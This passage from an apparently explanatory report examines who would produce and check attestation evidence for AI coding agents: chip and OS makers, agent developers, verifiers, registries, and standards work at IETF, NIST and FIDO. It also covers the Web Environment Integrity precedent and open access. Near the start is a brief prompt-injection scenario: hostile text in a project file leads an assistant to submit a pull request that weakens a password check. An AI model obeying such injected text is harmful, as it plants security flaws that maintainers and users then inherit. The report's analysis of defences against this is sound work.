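Even then, the signature would show only that a particular outcome and a particular machine state belong together. An investigator couldn't rerun the model and expect the same pull request, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Sokolov notes that exact repetition would require recording the random number generator's state and keeping the whole numerical process identical, since the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can change the result.

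Suppose hostile text in a project file leads the assistant to submit a pull request that weakens a password check. The machine, the harness and the model are genuine, and the connection ends at the intended endpoint. The user authorized a change to the file containing the check, so AEGIS would find no violation, and Sokolov's method would label the action "authorized" and "attested". A maintainer would still have to read the code to find the flaw.

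## Who would have to run the scheme, and who could be shut out

Even if the maintainers settle for evidence of which software acted and look for flaws in the code themselves, several organizations would still have to produce that evidence. A chip maker must certify a key, an operating system must measure the assistant, the assistant's developer must publish a hash, and somebody must compare the measurement with the hash. The code-hosting service controls none of the first three steps, and some of the organizations responsible for them compete with each other.

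### Who would do what

Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* assigns the attestation roles for an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic AI model. The scanner is the attester, and its maker and the AI vendor supply the endorsements and reference values. The verifier is DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and employs Trzupek. The regulator relies on DigiCert's result to confirm that the hospital runs the approved model, and a key broker relies on it before releasing the key that decrypts the model.

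The scanner is an easier case than the coding assistant. A regulator has approved one version of the model, so everyone agrees on the right hash, and the parties already deal with each other through contracts and audits. No regulator approves coding assistants, and the code-hosting service may never have heard of the assistant's developer. The table shows who would fill each role for the pull request.

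| Party and role | Duty | Main cost | Incentive | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and device makers, such as Intel, AMD and Apple (endorsers) | Certify attestation keys and revoke stolen ones | Secure manufacturing and years of support | Sales to customers who want proof | A key in a chip looks like a key in a file |
| Operating-system owners, such as Apple, Microsoft and Google (part of the attester) | Measure the agent before it starts, and publish hashes of the system | Engineering for many kinds of program | A safer platform, and more control over it | The evidence stops below the agent |
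| Agent developers (reference value providers) | Publish a hash for every build and withdraw flawed builds | A strict release process | Access to services that block unknown agents | The genuine agent looks like any other program |
| Model providers (reference value providers, and attesters for remote models) | Publish hashes of weights or sign a statement for each answer | Slower servers, and embarrassment if a model changes quietly | Buyers in regulated fields | The service has only a model's name |
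| Cloud operators (hosts of the attester) | Offer confidential virtual machines and confirm where each processor is | Special servers and staff | Customers with sensitive data | A valid report may come from a machine that its owner has attacked |
| Verifiers, such as DigiCert or Apple | Check evidence against current reference values | Constant updates and responsibility for mistakes | Fees, or influence over the market | Every service has to do its own checks |
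| Relying services, such as the code-hosting service | Ask for evidence, set the rules and help people who fail | Lost users and support requests | Less abuse and better records | Nobody else has a reason to take part |
| Whoever names classes and revokes them (no one yet) | Decide who may use a class name, settle disputes and announce withdrawals | Staff and legal risk | Fees or a public mandate | "The same assistant" means something different at each service |

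The party that does the work often isn't the one that benefits. For instance, Apple would have to open App Attest to command-line tools, but the code-hosting service would gain most of the added certainty. No organization does the job in the last row for agents. Formats such as CoRIM have a field for the class but don't specify who may fill it in.

### A year of reference values

As an illustration, suppose the assistant's developer supports three operating systems and two processor types and releases a new version every week:

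`3 × 2 × 52 = 312 builds a year`

If the developer permits four models with each build, the number of combinations is:

`312 × 4 = 1,248`

As in the earlier example, separate hashes shorten the list, here to 316 values. If the developer supports only the four latest releases, a verifier needs just 24 build hashes at a time. Publishing them is easy because the developer's build system can sign each one automatically at release, but they must reach verifiers before the update reaches users. Otherwise, the people who update fastest will be the first to fail verification. Hashes of the operating system have to come from its owner, and hashes of the weights from the model's maker. Trzupek lists the lack of a reference-value format for weights and adapters among the gaps in current standards, although firmware already has such formats.

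Withdrawing builds needs more judgement. If someone finds a serious flaw in the thirtieth release, six builds have to come off the list. The developer usually knows first but has a reason to wait, because withdrawing a build interrupts the work of paying customers. The verifier and the code-hosting service therefore each need a way to reject a build without the developer's agreement.

Attestation can also wrongly reject legitimate systems. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM, warns that one bad attestation signal in a data centre can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. On laptops, the damage would be smaller but spread across more users. Attestation kept failing for about 30 of 360,000 users of the iPhone app described earlier. At that rate, a service with a million users would lock out about 83 of them through no fault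 of their own. For scanners, Trzupek recommends checking at start-up and when releasing a key, but never during a procedure, with a safe fallback if a check fails. The code-hosting service could hold a pull request that fails attestation for human review instead of deleting it.

Someone also has to establish that the listed software should be on the list. A matching hash shows that the assistant is the published build, but that build might contain a back door. The Trusted Computing Group suggests two ways to make auditing affordable. A vendor can pay for one audit that all customers rely on, or it can publish its programs in an open repository backed by a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

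In the example, the auditor's workload is closer to 52 reviews than to 312, because the six builds in each release share most of their source code. The auditor still has to confirm that each build came from that source. For some open-source programs, anyone can do this by compiling the source and checking that the result matches the build byte for byte. Outsiders can't do this for a proprietary assistant because they don't have the source, so they depend on an auditor to whom the developer gives access. Few auditors could review every release within a week, so they would probably examine the release process and sample some builds.

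### Four possible verifiers

The choice of verifier decides whose word the code-hosting service takes. It also affects which agents can pass.

| Verifier | What it can see best | Conflict of interest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | The device and the operating system | May sell its own agents or run its own app store | Knows little about the model or the prompt |
| Agent developer's control plane | Accounts, sessions and the configured model | Vouches for its own product | Can't tell whether the user's laptop is honest |
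| Independent or federated body | Whatever the other parties send it | Depends on who pays | Needs reference values from everyone |
| Each service for itself | Whatever the caller sends it | Least, because the service bears the loss | Repeats work that small services can't afford |

App Attest comes closest to the first arrangement. The code-hosting service checks Apple's certificate itself, but it relies on Apple to judge the device. Apple can do this better than anyone else because it designs both the chip and the operating system. The drawback is that Apple also decides which kinds of program may request attestation.

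McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, describes the second arrangement and allows for the third. OAuth is the standard that many services use to issue access tokens. In OAuth, a company that runs thousands of agent sessions usually registers only once, so a service sees the same client identifier for all of them. McGuinness wants each session to have its own identity. For the coding assistant, the exchange would work roughly like this:

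1. The running copy of the assistant generates a key and logs in to its developer's control plane, the servers that start and supervise the sessions.
2. The control plane signs a statement that links the key to a unique identifier for that copy. It can add the agent platform, the main model and evidence about the machine.
3. The assistant presents the statement to an authorization server and proves that it holds the key.
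4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token that names the copy and works only with its key.
5. The code-hosting service reads the identifier in the token and can limit or block that one copy.

McGuinness calls the party in step 2 the agent attester, although its job is closer to that of a verifier in the IETF's architecture. It is typically the control plane but may be a separate party, such as an employer that vouches for the agents it runs on another company's platform. McGuinness distinguishes three tiers of assurance: the platform vouches for itself, the evidence is rooted in hardware, or an independent party vouches. A company must not present the first tier as either of the others.

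On a laptop, the first tier proves little about the software. The control plane attests that it gave the session to a logged-in account and linked the right key, not that the laptop has not been compromised. Anyone with the user's login can obtain a statement for their own key, so a script that steals the login could be identified as the assistant. Only the identifier is required, so the control plane need not name a model. If it does, the authorization server can't detect whether the model has since changed. McGuinness also doesn't define a test for whether software is an agent, and services must not base security on the "agent" label.

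The authorization server normally uses the hardware evidence without passing it on to the code-hosting service, partly for privacy, so the service has to rely on that server's decision. This makes little difference if the service runs its own authorization server, as large code-hosting services often do. McGuinness expects services that deal with previously unknown agents to keep lists of recognized attesters.

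An independent verifier could serve many companies at once. DigiCert already offers to check evidence and return a signed result. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a larger structure modelled on internet domain names:

- A governance authority would set policy, accredit the other bodies and publish the list of hardware makers whose certificates count.
- Registry operators would keep the databases, as Verisign does for .com.
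- Registrars would check an agent's hardware, enrol it and issue tokens, much as GoDaddy sells domain names.

Each hardware device could support at most one identity in a namespace, so creating thousands of false agents would be expensive. Agents without secure hardware could join at a lower tier and build a reputation. Until somebody sets up the governance authority, only organizations that issue identities under their own domain names can take part. Drake leaves the authority's form and membership to its founders, so the draft doesn't specify who would control the list of acceptable hardware.

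Drake's registry also wouldn't give the maintainers the information they want, because it identifies an individual agent and its hardware, not the build that is running. Drake calls it a "birth certificate office, not a police department". Its index links a permanent identity to a fingerprint of the device's hardware key, a link that anonymous attestation tries to avoid. The rule of one agent per device seems to suit a delivery robot better than a laptop with three coding assistants.

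If each service did its own checking, no outside verifier could favour its own products. But a service that accepted 20 assistants with the release schedule above would have to process `20 × 312 = 6,240` build hashes a year, and every other service would repeat the work. A large code-hosting service could manage this, but a volunteer-run package registry probably couldn't and would accept whatever its software supplier had chosen.

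The best arrangement would probably split the work among three parties. The platform owner would report on the device, the assistant's developer would publish the hashes, and a verifier that sells neither laptops nor agents would check the report against the hashes. The code-hosting service would make the final decision, as in the IETF's architecture, and could switch verifiers if one began to favour particular agents.

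### What a cloud operator can check and a customer can't

A hosted assistant involves another party, the cloud operator, which has information that nobody else has. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the operator can check whether an approved vendor made a machine, whether the machine passed through the supply chain as expected, and whether it is in the right data centre. The operator can also check that the software came from an approved repository and is the exact version meant for that machine. It can do this because it chooses the vendors and controls the deployment, while customers can see little of either.

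The operator can give customers a few of these facts, such as the vendor, the serial number and confirmation that the intended software is running. Customers can check the vendor's certificate themselves. This check is most useful when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because they would have to cooperate to deceive a customer. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes that safeguard. A serial number can still show that a customer got the promised machine, if the operator has honestly reported which machine that should be.

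Confirming that the "intended" software is running also wouldn't expose a compromised build that a government had forced the operator to deploy, because that build would be the intended one and its hash would match. The Trusted Computing Group says an unexplained hash has no real value against such a threat, which is one reason it wants audits and public logs. The cloud company's customer is the assistant's operator, not the code-hosting service, so the service doesn't even get the vendor's name unless the operator passes the information on.

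### Where coordination stands

Several organizations are working on agent identity, but they focus mostly on who authorized an agent and what it may do. Their documents differ greatly in status.

| Status | Document or project | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the IETF | RFC 9334; RFC 9711 | The attestation roles; the token format |
| Adopted by an IETF working group, unfinished | CoRIM | Reference values |
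| Adopted by an IETF working group, unfinished | Web Bot Auth's signature draft | Signed requests from an operator |
| Adopted by an IETF working group, unfinished | Attestation-Based Client Authentication | Proof to an authorization server that a client is genuine |
| Individual drafts | McGuinness; Drake; Okutomi's acceptance profile | Agent instances; registries; checks that all the evidence concerns one interaction |
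| Individual drafts, expired | The token drafts by Messous and colleagues and by Huang | Claims about models and capabilities |
| Outside the IETF, in development | TRACE; work by NIST and the FIDO Alliance | Records of what ran; guidance; delegation by users |

The most relevant draft is probably Attestation-Based Client Authentication, from the OAuth working group. A third party vouches for a copy of an app, which then proves to the authorization server that it holds the right key. McGuinness explains that the method puts nothing about the copy into the access token, so the code-hosting service would learn nothing about it directly. McGuinness's own draft fills that gap, but it depends on another individual draft by McGuinness and expires on 5 January 2027 unless renewed.

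The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began with a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organizational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. They planned to concentrate on agents inside companies and to postpone work on external agents from untrusted sources, such as one sending a pull request from a stranger's laptop. Their list of standards to consider included OAuth and the SPIFFE naming system, but not the IETF's attestation architecture or its token.

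*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Most respondents preferred to develop existing standards rather than replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of project. NIST has decided to include consumer agents.

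On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post by three of its staff and a colleague from MITRE. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under the ten tenets each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, minimal access that can be revoked, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet the tenets. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. The guide could show employers how to combine products, but it wouldn't require Apple or an agent developer to publish anything.

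The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication in April. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. A second group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for payments by agents. The first group wants to let services verify that an agent acts for a logged-in user and within set limits. That would help verify the developer's authority over the pull request, but an unofficial copy of the assistant could have the same authority.

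The FIDO Alliance has relevant experience with naming classes. It keeps a public list of login devices, with notices about known security problems and the certificates needed to check the devices' attestations. A list of agent classes could work similarly, but it would need updating far more often, because a security key may stay on sale for years while the assistant in the example changes every week.

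The Linux Foundation hosts TRACE as a neutral body, but it's less clear where the technical work will happen. Infosecurity Magazine initially reported that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host that work. It later corrected the article because the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. Neutral governance should make it easier for OPAQUE's competitors to join, but nobody has to produce or accept TRACE records.

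### Whether everyone is waiting for everyone else

Progress has been slow because no party has much reason to act first. Agent developers don't publish reference values because no service asks for them, and services don't ask because no agent could supply the evidence. Operating-system owners see little demand from developers or services.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) offers some support for this account. In April, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no protection against replay. Sharif concludes that developers won't fix this one by one. Encrypted web connections became nearly universal only after browsers, cloud companies and certificate authorities pushed for them, and Sharif expects agent identity to need similar pressure from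 platforms. The survey is Sharif's own and covers tool servers, not agents.

A scheme can start without wider agreement if outsiders have to do little. App Attest's first customers wrote both the app and the server that checked it, and Web Bot Auth only requires operators to publish a key and sign their requests. Coordination seems to fail mainly when several unrelated companies must act at once, as they must for the full chain of attestation from a laptop's chip to a pull request.

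The deadlock is also weaker if attestation is optional. Suppose one assistant in ten can attest. A service that required attestation would turn away nine in ten honest assistants, so no service would go first. But if a service kept attestation optional and reviewed attested pull requests faster, it would lose no existing users and would give developers a reason to join the scheme. The service would still have to pay for the checks before many agents used them.

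Employers are the most promising early buyers. A company that manages its developers' laptops can set their security options, install a local trust anchor and limit which programs run. It pays for the coding assistant, so it can require the vendor to publish hashes as a condition of the contract. It often controls the private repository too. The employer would therefore control several of the items in the table, and in McGuinness's scheme it could also be the independent attester.

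There are signs of demand for attestation among employers. Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security system can now discover 35 more types of agent on company computers and apply access rules based on an agent's risk. Discovering an agent isn't the same as attesting it, but a company that has found unapproved agents may want evidence that the approved ones are genuine. An employer's checks don't automatically help others. An open-source project that receives a pull request from one of those computers would have to trust the employer's verifier or see the evidence itself. The more lasting benefit would come from developers starting to publish hashes, which other verifiers could also use.

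Owners of valuable models might also fund the scheme, because attestation can protect their property. In Trzupek's scanner, the AI vendor's weights decrypt only on an approved machine, so the vendor benefits even if the hospital never looks at the attestation evidence. The same checks provide that evidence to hospitals and regulators.

Large consumer services have a different kind of influence, because an agent developer they have blocked would have a strong reason to meet their conditions for getting back in. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). Descope, whose product launch the article announces, argues that smaller businesses can't afford to block agents because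 they would lose sales to competitors. The argument is plausible, though Descope sells an alternative to blocking. Its product supports the Personal Agent Protocol, a draft that Meta and the company Sierra published in October, which lets a business verify an agent's identity and tie a session to that agent. The protocol is another sign that services want identified agents, though an agent can be identified without being attested.

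### The Web Environment Integrity precedent

Buyers and platforms strong enough to break the deadlock could also use attestation to decide which agents people may use. A service that accepts only listed builds on approved operating systems excludes malware, but also a fork of an open-source assistant, a copy that its user has changed to work with a screen reader, and perhaps every agent on a version of Linux that no large company supports. The owner of an operating system could delay or refuse attestation for agents that compete with its own.

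Google faced this objection in 2023, when some of its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity. A website would have asked the visitor's browser for proof of the environment it was running in. The browser would have obtained a signed verdict from an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, and passed it to the website. The engineers wanted to let websites detect bots, fake advertising views and compromised devices while tracking people less.

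Mozilla and the makers of the browsers Brave and Vivaldi opposed the plan, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They feared that websites would refuse any browser or operating system that the main attesters didn't approve, and that Google would gain power over its competitors' browsers. In November 2023, the Chrome team said it was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

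The precedent doesn't settle the question for agents. Apple had introduced a related system in 2022, Private Access Tokens, which let a website confirm that a visitor was using a genuine device without identifying the device. It met much less resistance and remained in use. A browser is most people's only way to reach a website, whereas a developer whose assistant fails the check can still open the pull request by hand. The maintainers also have a narrower reason for asking than a news site that wants to count its readers.

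Those differences may shrink if people come to rely on agents for shopping, banking and work. Blocking an agent would then be close to blocking the person who uses it, particularly someone who finds ordinary websites hard to use. The recent blocks by Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, and JPMorgan Chase show that large companies will exclude outside agents when they see a reason to. Better identification would help such companies admit well-behaved agents, but it would also make it easier to enforce a ban on a competitor's agent.

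### How a scheme could stay open

The service could match an agent's privileges to the strength of its evidence instead of accepting or refusing it outright. The code-hosting service might let an agent without attestation open pull requests but require a human to review them before merging. An attested assistant might get faster review, and only an assistant with strong evidence could change release settings. McGuinness's tiers and Drake's lower tier for agents without secure hardware would both allow this.

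Grading works only as long as the lowest grade remains useful. If maintainers have time to read 20 pull requests a day and 50 attested ones arrive, an unattested fix may never be read, even though no one has banned it. Google's engineers considered a safeguard against a similar problem, called a holdback. A small share of devices would have behaved as if they couldn't attest, so that a website couldn't insist on attestation without turning away honest visitors. With a holdback of 5%, a service that received 10,000 requests a day from genuine assistants would refuse 500 of them if it demanded proof. That would deter services from demanding it, but such refusals would be intolerable for an operation that needs proof, such as publishing a release, so a holdback could apply only to routine requests.

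A service can also accept several roots of trust. It might recognize evidence from Apple, from makers of TPMs, from cloud operators and from employers, so that no single company could shut an agent out everywhere. The cost is that an attacker needs only one weak root. If the service accepts five and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%:

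`1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096`

Somebody therefore has to set a minimum standard for roots and remove those that fall below it. The extra roots were meant to spread out the power to exclude, but whoever does this would hold some of that power, so their rules and appeals process would be important. The service could also limit the damage by treating roots differently, for example by accepting an employer's root only for that employer's projects.

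If anyone could register a class, forks and small developers could take part in the scheme. Drake already lets anyone with a domain name issue identities under that domain. In Descope's product, an agent can identify itself through a document its developer hosts, without registering with each business in advance. A fork could similarly publish its own class name and hashes and build its own reputation, without pretending to be the original assistant.

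Registration can't also mean approval, because malware authors can buy domain names too. McGuinness advises authorization servers not to trust an attester just because a client names it in its own document, and suggests a list of approved attesters. If large services all copied the same short list, a fork could get a name through open registration but would still have no access to those services. Public criteria for approval would help, especially if developers could meet them without paying for an audit. An open-source project could publish its source, let anyone reproduce its builds and record each release in a transparency log. It might then meet the criteria better than a proprietary competitor.

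None of this helps someone who changes a few lines of the assistant for private use. Such a copy has no public class and no reputation, and most people would not take the trouble to register it. Its pull requests would be read only if maintainers were still willing to read contributions that arrive without evidence.
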